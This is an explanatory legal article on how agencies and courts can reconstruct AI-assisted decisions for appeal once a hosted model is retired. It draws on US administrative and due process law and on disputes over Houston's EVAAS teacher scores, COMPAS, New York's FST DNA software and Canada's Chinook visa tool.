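# Reconstructing AI-assisted legal decisions for appeal after the model is retired

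## What an appeal examines, and what is lost when a model is retired

Public agencies and courts have begun to use AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, to summarize evidence, propose results and draft the reasons for legal decisions. An official or a judge signs the decision and remains answerable for it. The losing side can usually appeal, and the appeal may reach a judge a year or more later. Often the AI is a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's servers, so the agency never holds a copy. The vendor can withdraw the model while the appeal is pending, leaving the agency to defend a decision it reached with the help of software it can no longer run. How well it can do so depends largely on what someone saved on the day of the decision.

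An invented case shows the difficulty. Joan Pruitt, a former school cook with rheumatoid arthritis, receives a monthly disability allowance from a federal agency. In March the agency reviews her claim. A caseworker opens her 212-page medical file in a program that a contractor has built on a hosted model, and presses a button marked "draft decision". The program sends the model the file, two passages from the agency's manual, and standing instructions that the caseworker has never seen. The model returns a two-page letter denying further payment. The stated ground is that Pruitt can do desk work, because a physiotherapist recorded better grip strength in October. The letter closes with a stock sentence saying that the agency considered all the medical evidence. The file also contains a rheumatologist's letter from January reporting a relapse, but the draft does not mention it. The caseworker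 softens two sentences and signs the letter.

Pruitt loses an internal review decided on documents alone, and sues. A judge takes up the case fourteen months after the letter, and by then the vendor has withdrawn the model. The agency still has the signed letter and the medical file, but it kept no copy of the instructions, the manual passages or the unedited draft, and nobody recorded which version of the model produced the draft.

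### The record and the reasons

Judicial review of a federal agency's decision starts with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 706 requires courts to review "the whole record" and set aside agency action that is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. State agencies are governed by their own statutes, and the Constitution applies to both federal and state agencies. The leading cases long predate AI.

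The most important of these cases is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). In the late 1960s the Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis, although Congress had barred federal money for such routes unless no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. He published no findings and gave no reasons. When citizens sued, the government filed affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that he had made the decision himself and that it was supportable. The lower courts accepted the affidavits, but Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, dismissed them as post hoc rationalizations, meaning reasons offered after a decision that were not the official's reasons for making it. He sent the case back for review on the materials the Secretary had before him when he decided. Those materials are the administrative record, on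 which a reviewing court normally judges a decision.

Marshall also said a court may have officials testify if they gave no findings at the time, since that may be the only way to learn what they did. If they did give findings, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Pruitt's caseworker signed a letter with reasons in it, so this stricter requirement probably applies, and showing that a machine wrote the first draft may not be enough to meet it.

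A short explanation can be enough for a court to review a decision if it gives the deciding reason. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, had refused a charter for a new bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. In his second letter to the applicants, he wrote little more than that he could not find a need for the bank, and he listed the deposits of five institutions already in the area. An appeals court found this too unclear to review and ordered a trial with new evidence. The Supreme Court overturned that order. It held that review should center on "the administrative record already in existence", and that if an explanation is inadequate, the agency should provide a fuller one by affidavit or testimony. The justices acknowledged that the letter was curt, but it gave the deciding reason, and the refusal had to stand or fall on that reason. A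 short letter drafted by a model could pass the same test.

The contents of the record are less settled. On a broad reading, the whole record means all materials the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, whether or not the agency filed them. *A Record of What?* (Alter, 2020) describes older cases that left out most internal documents, including staff memoranda, and newer district court rulings that include drafts, emails and meeting notes. The difference can be very large. When the government ended DACA, a program that protected some 800,000 people from deportation, the record it offered was fourteen public documents totaling 256 pages. Alter favors the broad reading, arguing that a court cannot otherwise check whether the agency reasoned its way to the result.

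A prompt and a machine-written draft look much like a memorandum from junior staff. Pruitt would probably not see them under the older approach, but she has a fair claim to them under the newer one. The same dispute arose over ChatGPT exchanges in the litigation about terminated US humanities grants. She also cannot count on forcing the agency to hand them over. Currey (2024), in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims*, finds a strong presumption that the court reads only what the agency files. Courts have split on whether a challenger who adds a constitutional claim can get access to more.

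The record matters because a court tests the agency's reasons against it, and the court considers only the reasons the agency itself relied on. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought while it was reviewing their plans to reorganize the company. It based the refusal on principles of fairness from earlier court decisions, but the justices found that those principles did not cover these purchases. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing its long experience with reorganizations. The justices declined to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it. Congress had given the judgment to the agency, and a court that supplied a better reason would be exercising that judgment in the agency's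 place.

When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1947, the Commission had reached the same result for new and better reasons, and the Court upheld it. The justices added that an agency must state the basis of its action clearly enough that a court need not guess at it. So if Pruitt wins because the March letter was badly reasoned, the agency may deny her again with a better-reasoned letter.

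*Chenery* does not apply in the same way to appeals from one court to another. The Supreme Court noted there that an appeals court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, unless the result depends on a fact that only a jury can find and none has found. If a judge took a legal argument from a chatbot, the appeals court can decide the legal question itself, so how the judge came by the argument may not matter.

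The last piece is the link between evidence and result. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a safety regulator's decision to drop a rule that cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The regulator's reason was that drivers would detach the belts. It never discussed requiring airbags alone. The justices asked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and said that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency

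- relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise.

They also refused to hear reasons that lawyers thought of later.

This is Pruitt's best argument, and she needs nothing from the vendor to make it. Comparing the letter with the medical file shows that the agency relied on an October note and passed over a January relapse. The agency's lawyers cannot now tell the judge that the rheumatologist was unpersuasive, because nobody gave that reason in March.

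Her position is worse if the omission is harder to see. If the program could send only the first 150 pages of any file to the model, and the rheumatologist's letter was on page 180, the stock sentence about considering all the evidence would be false unless the caseworker read the rest herself. But courts presume that officials did their work properly. A saved copy of the request to the model would rebut that presumption, but nothing in the decision letter or the medical file would.

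### Notice and a fair chance to contest

The Constitution separately requires due process, which governs what the government owes a person before or after it takes something away. New York City used to end welfare payments after sending a letter with reasons and reviewing the case on paper, and it offered a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a hearing must come first. The recipient must have notice that details the reasons, a chance to speak to the decision-maker in person, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial and should give reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. The Court gave the most weight to the fact that an eligible person cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on during the dispute.

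For an AI-drafted letter, the duty to indicate the evidence matters most. A caseworker who adopts a draft without opening the file has, in practice, relied on the model's summary of the file. Whether the duty then extends to the summary is an open question that *Goldberg* does not resolve, though a recipient who never learns that the summary exists can hardly contest it.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out the test that judges still use to decide how much procedure is due. They weigh the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including what the safeguards would cost. Eldridge had lost Social Security disability payments. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the payments stopped, though he could have a full hearing later. It reasoned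 partly that disability benefits do not depend on financial need and that such cases rest mostly on written medical reports.

In Pruitt's case, the private interest is a monthly income, which is substantial, though the Court in *Mathews* ranked it below welfare. The risk of error depends on the program. If it drops the ends of long files, errors will be common among the sickest claimants, who tend to have the longest files. The most effective safeguard, and the most expensive, would be to have a person read the whole file before payments stop. Giving Pruitt the model's input and output would let her find the missing page herself. Her entire file is less than one megabyte at about 3,000 characters a page, so storage costs almost nothing, but someone must still find the text and remove other people's data before giving it to her.

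The agency cannot keep the model itself available on its own. It would need archival access, which is a right or arrangement to use or test a model after the vendor has withdrawn it. The balance therefore gives decent support for a duty to save and disclose the texts, but much weaker support for a right to a working model. This is a prediction, since neither case involved AI. Both cases also concerned people who were already receiving benefits, and neither settled what the government owes a first-time applicant.

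### The parts of one model call

A model call is one request from a program to a model, and the model's answer. In Pruitt's case, the caseworker saw a button and a letter, but the call had more parts, and different organizations held them.

| Part | What it is | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | One fixed, dated version of a model. Its core is the weights, the learned numbers that, with the software that runs them, make up the model | The vendor. The agency can hold only the snapshot's name |
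| System prompt | Standing instructions that go to the model with every request, often unseen by the person using it | The contractor that built the program, or the vendor in the case of an ordinary chatbot |
| User prompt | The request in this case, with the text of the file as the program sent it | The agency or its contractor, if the program keeps logs. The vendor may hold a copy for a limited time |
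| Retrieved material | Documents or passages that software looks up and adds to the prompt before the model answers, such as the two manual passages | The agency or contractor, in a document store whose contents change |
| Sampling settings | Numbers that control how much chance enters the choice of words, and how long the answer may be | The contractor's code, or the vendor's defaults |
| Output | The text that came back, before anyone changed it | The agency, if it saved the draft apart from the final letter |
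| Human edits | The differences between the output and the signed letter | The agency, in the document's version history |

Deprecation is the vendor's notice that it will withdraw a model, and retirement is the day the model becomes unavailable. An agency that watches for deprecation notices has some time to test the model or copy what it needs before retirement.

Retiring the model removes only the item in the top row of the table. The other rows are text or a short list of numbers, which an agency can keep for as long as it likes. Most of the loss in Pruitt's case therefore happened in March, when the program discarded the request and the draft. A judge who heard her case a week later would have found the same gaps in the record. The model would still have been available, but it would have helped only a little because nobody had kept the exact request.

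Programs often call a model by an alias, a name the vendor can switch to a different snapshot without any change by the user. If the log holds only the alias, the agency cannot tell from its own records which snapshot answered in March and has to ask the vendor. A good decision file, meaning everything saved about the AI's part in one decision, would therefore include the exact snapshot name along with the other six rows.

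### Four meanings of "reconstruct"

When a lawyer asks an agency to reconstruct a decision, the request can mean four different things, and the law treats them very differently.

Reconstructing a decision can mean retrieving what someone saved. The law requires this kind of reconstruction, because the agency must give the court the materials it had when it decided. Whether that includes prompts and drafts depends on how broadly the court interprets "the record". Even if it does, nobody can retrieve a draft that the program never stored.

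Reconstructing a decision can also mean explaining it. The law requires this too, and the explanation must be the agency's own reason from the time, which officials may later expand on but not replace. The model is little help here even while it still runs. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that an official who asks an AI system to justify a proposal may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how the system arrived at it. An explanation requested from the model in May of the following year would be new text, produced after the decision.

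Engineers are more likely to mean a re-run, which sends the saved inputs to the same snapshot again. No general rule of American administrative law requires one. When the snapshot is gone, the agency can try a substitute run, which sends the saved inputs to a different model. The result is evidence of what the other model writes. If the agency offered that result as the ground for the March decision, it would be giving an almost pure post hoc rationalization.

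Finally, it can mean deciding afresh, with a new official assessing Pruitt's condition. The law provides for this in some appeals and as a remedy after a successful one. The new decision replaces the March decision, and may not explain at all how the agency reached the earlier one.

Asking for a re-run may seem odd, because it holds the model's contribution to a standard that no human decision meets. If the caseworker had written the letter unaided, no court would give her the same file fourteen months later to see whether she would write the same letter again.

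One reason is that a court can sometimes question a person. *Overton Park* allows for testimony where the written record doesn't explain the decision. The nearest equivalent for a model is an experiment. If the snapshot still runs and the inputs were saved, Pruitt's expert could send the request many times with the rheumatologist's letter and many times without it, then compare the drafts. This would provide evidence of whether the letter made a difference, which an interview with the caseworker could not.

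Scale is another reason, because the same snapshot and system prompt may have drafted thousands of letters, and a defect in one is likely to recur in others. The law professor Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, argues that agencies may rely on an AI tool if they have validated it (shown that it performs as intended) and remain responsible for the decision. He is writing mainly about policy decisions, but the point also applies to benefits, where a tool repeats the same task and an agency can measure its errors. Test results from before March could be enough for Pruitt's judge. If the agency never tested the model, it can't do so after the model is retired.

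However, the caseworker, not the model, made the decision, and a court judges the reasons she adopted. Jones and Ünel, writing about regulations, expect that courts will seldom examine how an agency used AI if its stated reasons are sound, unless something else suggests that the agency relied on AI too heavily. Re-running the model also provides weaker evidence than it might seem, because identical inputs can produce different outputs.

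Which argument is stronger seems to depend on how much of the decision rests on output that nobody can check in another way. A judge can compare every reason in Pruitt's letter with her medical file, so she loses little if the program can't be run again. Suppose instead that the program had returned only a score, 71 for capacity to work, and that the agency stops payment above 70. With no reasons to check, a court would have to trust the number or find a way to test the program that produced it.

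### Rehearing and deferential review

How much this matters depends on the standard of review, which sets how much the reviewer must defer to the original decision. In de novo review, the reviewer decides the question anew. Federal courts more often defer. After a formal hearing, they ask whether substantial evidence supports the findings, meaning enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept them. For most other decisions, they ask whether the decision was arbitrary, which is the *State Farm* test.

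A full rehearing can make reconstruction unnecessary. The Supreme Court described one in *Goldberg*. Under New York's rules at the time, a welfare recipient who had lost benefits could appear before an independent state hearing officer, give evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and a recipient who won received everything wrongly withheld. Such an officer would examine Pruitt's hands and her doctors' letters, so neither the AI-drafted letter nor the model's retirement would matter.

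In deferential review, by contrast, the judge asks whether the agency could reasonably have found that Pruitt is not disabled, given the information it had in March and the reasons it gave then. He does not decide for himself whether she is disabled. Because he is reviewing the old decision itself, new evidence about her health cannot replace the materials behind that decision if they are missing.

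Pruitt cannot simply choose the rehearing. Marshall confined de novo review in federal court under section 706 to cases in which the agency used inadequate fact-finding procedures to decide an individual matter, and to suits to enforce an agency's action in which new issues arise. In *Camp* the Supreme Court said that a poor explanation alone does not qualify. Pruitt might argue that a program which cuts off long files is an inadequate fact-finding procedure. The argument is plausible, but she would need to prove what the program did, and the proof was in the request, which nobody saved.

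A rehearing inside the agency, where a statute or regulation provides one, avoids that problem but has drawbacks. Pruitt may wait months without income, and witnesses may forget what her condition was in March. If she loses again, a court will review the hearing officer's decision with deference. If the officer used a model to draft that decision, the agency needs a decision file for it too. And if the program cut off every long file at page 150, a rehearing corrects the result only for Pruitt.

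## Houston's teacher scores and New York's DNA software: checking a closed program's result

A bare score comes without written reasons like those in Joan Pruitt's letter, so checking it means recomputing it or testing the program. Two disputes from before language models show how hard that can be. Teachers in Houston could lose their jobs over scores that a private company calculated in secret. In New York City, prosecutors used results from a DNA program that the crime laboratory kept closed to outsiders and later withdrew.

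### Scores that no teacher could recompute

The Houston Independent School District began moving to a "data driven" appraisal system in 2010. From the 2011–12 school year, it rated teachers partly on their students' performance, which counted for half of the overall appraisal from 2012 through 2014. To measure that performance, the district licensed the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) from the software company SAS. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), written by Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how the scores worked and how the district used them.

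EVAAS compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance. A score of 2 or more rated the teacher "well above" expected growth, a score from −1 up to 1 meant no detectable difference, and a score below −2 rated the teacher "well below". A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

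In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set out to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective and judged principals partly on progress toward that goal. The share of those teachers who left rose from 20.3 to 25 percent over the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

Nobody outside SAS could recompute a score. The company treated its source code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district never audited the scores and conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own. The teachers' expert saw far more of the underlying code than any teacher could, but he could not reproduce the scores either. A full calculation also required the results of all the teacher's past and present students, and of the students across the state used for comparison. A teacher could look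 up, at most, a limited set of results from her own campus.

The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct one. It explained in an FAQ that changing one teacher's information meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay again, and the new run might change every other teacher's report. Smith was troubled by the cost argument, and more so by the "house-of-cards fragility" of a system in which one wrong score could alter all the rest. If each score depended on the others, no teacher could verify hers without the data behind everyone's.

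Earlier decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, require that a teacher facing dismissal be told the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith applied that standard, citing *Mathews* on the risk of mistakes. He counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right data and with working software, whether or not the method measured good teaching.

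Smith's main precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they wanted their own tests, the samples no longer existed. The Fifth Circuit overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's general methods and had cross-examined its director. The laboratory reports were the only meaningful evidence against them, and they could not check those reports without the samples. Smith held that the teachers were in the same position.

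*Banks* is closer to the case of a retired model than to Houston's, because SAS still had its program, while the urine samples no longer existed. Under the reasoning in *Banks*, an agency could lose because its evidence can no longer be checked, even if it had nothing to hide. But the controllers won because the tests were the only evidence against them. An agency that also has a medical file, as Pruitt's does, would have other evidence to rely on, which the aviation agency lacked.

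Houston argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but added that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on an algorithm too secret for due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. An agency can therefore lose its case even if trade secrecy keeps the code out of court.

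The district also argued that nobody had a right to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith answered that EVAAS scores ran to two decimal places and that an error of one hundredth could change a rating. He was also unpersuaded by the district's claim that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score. The district had adopted an official goal of removing most low-scoring teachers, and he found it hard to believe that its own hearing officers would disregard the scores.

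The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to have any rational connection with good teaching, but their own expert had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The teachers' equal protection claim alleged that supervisors were pressed to bring classroom ratings into line with EVAAS scores, and it failed because Smith did not regard this as a system for classifying people. The district could therefore use a crude measure, provided that a teacher could check whether SAS had calculated it correctly.

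This ruling came from one trial-level judge, who decided only that the district could not win the due process claim without a trial. Houston had already ended its SAS contract in 2016, but the lawsuit continued because the teachers wanted an order against future use of EVAAS, which the district was still considering.

Education Week (2017) reported in October that the two sides had settled. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, the district gave up the method. The American Federation of Teachers said in a statement that the settlement ended the use of value-added scores to terminate teachers "as a practical matter", because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. By the union's account, a vendor whose scores teachers could verify might still be acceptable.

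### A secret risk score at sentencing

In July 2016, ten months before Smith's ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a proprietary score in criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis had received six years for attempting to flee the police, and the judge had considered his result from COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the tool's maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how its algorithm worked. Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him due process by preventing him from challenging the tool's scientific validity.

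The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis but restricted how judges may use the COMPAS score. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a defendant can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must carry written warnings about the secrecy of the method and the lack of any validation study in Wisconsin. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson stressed that the judge has to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

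As rules of law, the two decisions are fairly consistent. Smith cited *Loomis* and described COMPAS in that case as a "non-determinative factor". If the Wisconsin judge followed the rules, the sentence would still stand without the score because he gave other reasons for it. In Houston, the district had sent four teachers letters stating that its board had accepted the superintendent's recommendation to terminate them for a lack of student progress "as reflected by value-added scores". The letters gave little other reason for the terminations.

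The two courts also considered different kinds of error. The Wisconsin court considered whether secrecy stopped Loomis from attacking the science behind COMPAS. Houston's teachers attacked the science behind EVAAS and lost on that point, but won on the question of whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. A COMPAS result also starts from answers about one person, who can correct them if he sees them, whereas a Houston teacher's score drew on the results of students she had never taught.

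Like Houston's teachers, Loomis had no way to check the program's arithmetic, and a general warning about a tool won't reveal an error in one defendant's score. The Wisconsin rule works only if judges give the score a minor role. Smith rejected Houston's assurance that its scores played a minor role because the district's written policies contradicted it. A defendant will rarely have such evidence. A judge who has read the words "high risk" can list several independent reasons for a sentence without knowing how much the score affected the weight he gave them.

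### New York's DNA program

New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) belonged to the government. Employees of the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which includes the crime laboratory, invented it to interpret mixtures of DNA from two or three people. A gun that several people have handled may carry such a mixture, often in tiny amounts.

The laboratory examined 15 positions in the genome, known as loci. A person has two genetic variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. In a mixture, an analyst often can't tell which alleles belong together. Some may fail to register in the test, and stray ones may appear through contamination. FST used estimated rates for both problems to calculate a likelihood ratio:

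LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA result, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the alternative that only unknown people did. The program calculated a ratio for each locus and multiplied the ratios together. It did this once for each of four population groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), using that group's allele frequencies, and the laboratory reported the lowest result. In *People v. Thompson*, a Manhattan gun case, prosecutors planned to tell the jury that the DNA on a handgun was about 21,800 times more likely if it came from Marcus Thompson and two strangers than if it came from three strangers. The laboratory described any ratio over 1,000 as "very strong support".

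The laboratory began using FST in casework in 2011 and used it in about 1,350 cases. It refused requests for the source code, saying the code was proprietary. A state commission had approved the program on the advice of a scientific subcommittee, but the news organization ProPublica found that the subcommittee had not seen the code either. On January 1, 2017, the laboratory replaced FST with a commercial program, STRmix. It attributed the change to new FBI standards and denied that FST was deficient.

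The code became public through the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson, whom FST had linked to two guns, with ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant. She became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand it over, but her protective order barred the defense from sharing or discussing it. Johnson pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 28 months. In September 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order, and she did so in October after the laboratory did not oppose the request. ProPublica announced in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* that it had posted the code online. The laboratory had stopped using FST for new cases nine months earlier.

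Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist and the defense expert in Johnson's case, had found a function in the code that the laboratory's publications and sworn testimony did not describe. FST added up the population frequencies of all the alleles detected at a locus. If the total reached 97 percent in any of the four groups, the function dropped the locus from the calculation, and the report did not disclose this. Nearly everyone's alleles would fit such a locus, so it is weak evidence against a person whose alleles fit but can be strong evidence in favor of someone whose alleles do not.

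Suppose fourteen loci together give a ratio of 200, and the fifteenth, where the suspect's alleles are missing from the mixture, gives 0.01. The ratio for all fifteen is 2, which the laboratory would call "limited" support for the prosecution, but if the function drops the fifteenth, the ratio stays at 200, or "strong" support.

The function probably dates from the program's first months. Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, said in a 2017 affidavit that soon after casework began, his colleagues found a mathematical problem that could skew results. They took FST offline, rewrote parts of it and resumed work in mid-2011 after a "performance check". They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission, because in Lien's view the method had not changed.

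Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) tested that view in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. They installed the public version of FST on an ordinary virtual machine and ran it twice on the 439 laboratory-made mixtures from the medical examiner's validation study, once with the function on and once with it off. The function dropped data in 104 mixtures, or 23.7 percent.

The consequences for individual results were usually small. Among 1,245 comparisons with people whose DNA was in a mixture, 36 moved to a different verbal category. The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people each who had not contributed to them. By their count, five of these 28,000 comparisons changed from correctly pointing away from a person to wrongly implicating him, and a similar number changed in the other direction. They also judged that the ratios overall skewed toward including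 innocent people. Adams and two defense lawyers co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral audit. But the paper reported no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants, and anyone can download the code and repeat the work.

The laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as stylistic and continued to defend FST. *Examination of aspects of a probabilistic genotyping tool* gives a more mixed assessment, based on tests of a near copy of FST's model on simulated three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a locus favored the suspect when the mixture showed six alleles there and hurt him when it showed five. The function did not always favor the same side, so a defendant would need to know what it did in his own case.

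### What the appeal courts did

The main appeal, *People v Williams* (2020), came from a fatal shooting in the Bronx in 2008. Standard testing could not connect Cadman Williams to DNA on the gun. More sensitive testing, followed by FST, produced a ratio in the millions. Before trial, his lawyers asked for a *Frye* hearing, at which New York courts decide whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. The trial judge refused, relying on earlier rulings and the state subcommittee's approval.

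New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the trial judge should have granted the hearing. Judge Fahey, writing for the majority, objected that the only developer of FST was also its only user, which he called "an invitation to bias". Prosecutors complained that Williams had offered too little evidence of scientific disagreement, but Fahey replied that outside scientists could hardly criticize a program they had not been able to study. Chief Judge DiFiore agreed that a hearing was necessary, but thought the majority had been unfair to the laboratory and had paid too little attention to the state's oversight of it.

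The court still affirmed Williams's conviction because it concluded that the mistake had made no difference to the verdict. The jury had seen video of the shooting and heard from an eyewitness, and Williams's former girlfriend had testified that he admitted shooting someone. On the same day, in *People v Foster-Bey* (2020), the court found that another trial judge had been wrong to deny a hearing on FST, and again affirmed the conviction.

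Other defendants had more success challenging FST evidence. In June 2020 the New York Appellate Digest (2020) reported that the Second Department, an intermediate appeals court, had reversed a conviction and ordered a new trial because the judge had admitted FST evidence without a hearing. In a later case the New York Court of Appeals found the same error but called it harmless because the other evidence of guilt was overwhelming. Whether a successful challenge to FST led to a new trial thus depended heavily on the strength of the prosecution's other evidence.

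The courts based these decisions on the missing hearing, so nobody had to run FST again. In *Williams* the judges said they had to assess the trial court's ruling by the scientific knowledge at the time it was made. That excluded most of what experts later learned from the code. Courts can still do this kind of review after a program is retired, because they are deciding whether the trial judge had good enough grounds to admit the evidence.

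Retiring a program can even hurt the party that relies on its results. Judge Mark Dwyer, who had excluded FST results in 2015 after a long hearing, excluded them again in *Thompson* in October 2017. Prosecutors had to show that scientists now accepted the method, but scientists had little reason to study a program that only one laboratory had ever used and had since dropped. When Dwyer published his full reasons in 2019, the year before *Williams* was decided, he conceded that most trial judges had disagreed with him and that his earlier opinion was "essentially a dead letter". He wrote anyway, partly for defendants who might still want to challenge FST on appeal.

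In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the Court of Appeals upheld the use of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program whose developer also claimed its source code as a trade secret. The trial judge had held a *Frye* hearing and found general acceptance. A closed program can therefore be admitted in New York if other evidence persuades a judge that scientists accept its method. That acceptance does not establish whether the program calculated correctly in a particular case, which is the question that mattered to Smith in Houston.

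### Running a retired program

FST's retirement did little to prevent technical review, and in some respects the program was easy to review. It applied fixed formulas and stored frequencies, so the same inputs should always give the same ratio. Matthews and colleagues could therefore attribute any difference between their two runs to the function they had switched off. An expert with the laboratory's data for a particular defendant could run the same comparison to see whether the function affected that defendant's result.

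Getting the same answer again is no evidence that it is right, however. Re-running FST would have dropped the same loci and returned the same ratio every time. Adams found the function by reading the code, and the researchers measured its effect by changing the code. Such experiments are easier to interpret when the program gives consistent answers. Access to the program matters as much as its survival, which is why Matthews and colleagues want laboratories to favor open software when buying.

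Checking a result also depends on having the right version of the program. The laboratory has never released the code from before the 2011 rewrite. The researchers imitated it by disabling one function in version 2.5, but they could not rule out other differences. The validation data was also hard to obtain. The medical examiner never published it and produced it in 2012 only after litigation, on paper, so the defense had to scan the pages and transcribe part of them.

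Some of FST's inputs were human judgments. Before running it, an analyst had to decide how many people had contributed to a mixture, and the ratio could change dramatically with the answer. FST then treated that number as certain. An expert would need to know the analyst's number to reproduce a result, and would also need the reasons for choosing it to assess the result.

In two of the cases Dwyer decided in 2017, the laboratory reanalyzed the DNA mixtures with a newer program, STRmix, and did not reproduce FST's results. In Johnnie Jackson's case, FST had given a ratio of 52.4 million, based on an assumed three contributors. The new analysis found four, and STRmix as the laboratory used it could not calculate a ratio for four. In David Seepersad's case, the first analyst assumed two contributors and obtained a ratio of 172 million. A later analyst using STRmix concluded there were three,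 and the ratio was many orders of magnitude higher.

Neither result can confirm or refute the FST calculation, because both the software and the number of contributors had changed. A substitute program can come closer if someone designs it for that purpose. In *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, Buckleton and Curran (2020) group FST with LRmix and Lab Retriever, which use a similar method. Clarkson University researchers have run another program, EuroForMix, with settings tuned to bring it closer to FST. Even then, if two programs agreed, that would support the evidence against a defendant but would not show that FST had handled it correctly.

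A new analysis may still help a court that has ordered a new trial, because the question is whether the defendant's DNA is on the gun. The laboratory can run a better program on the old test data and present the new result. Houston's teachers had no comparable remedy. SAS still had the software and could have run it again, but the district would not pay to recalculate one score, and the teachers could not run the software themselves. With a hosted model, a person may face both problems in turn, because the vendor keeps the weights private while the model is in service and then withdraws it.

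## Canada: deleted visa working notes and the duty to keep every software version

A Canadian federal directive that took effect in 2019, before hosted language models were in common use, covers proprietary software that helps decide cases. Departments must obtain every released version of the software and keep the right to test it for a court case. Visa officers processed applications in bulk with a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, but the immigration department did not keep the spreadsheets, so it has gone to court without the working files behind its decisions. The department says Chinook was not AI, but the rulings about it show how Canadian judges respond when a department has kept the signed reasons for a decision but not the working files.

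### How officers used Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps its case files in a database called the Global Case Management System (GCMS). Chinook is a separate tool for processing large numbers of applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. According to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, immigration officers and in-house technical staff built the first version in Microsoft Excel, using its built-in programming language. Some offices later used a web or cloud version.

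Chinook takes information from GCMS, such as marital status, and displays it in a form that is easier to read. IRCC's *OLLO — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, explains that the tool sorts applications by their status in GCMS. It can also show keywords and risk indicators, which officers propose and the tool does not generate. A keyword may count in an applicant's favor, for example by marking someone who needs a quick answer because she is traveling to a wedding. The officer can open the application materials while working in Chinook. Chinook's Module 4 then offers ready-written reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant, according to the Federal Court in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, put the efficiency gain at 18 to 30 percent.

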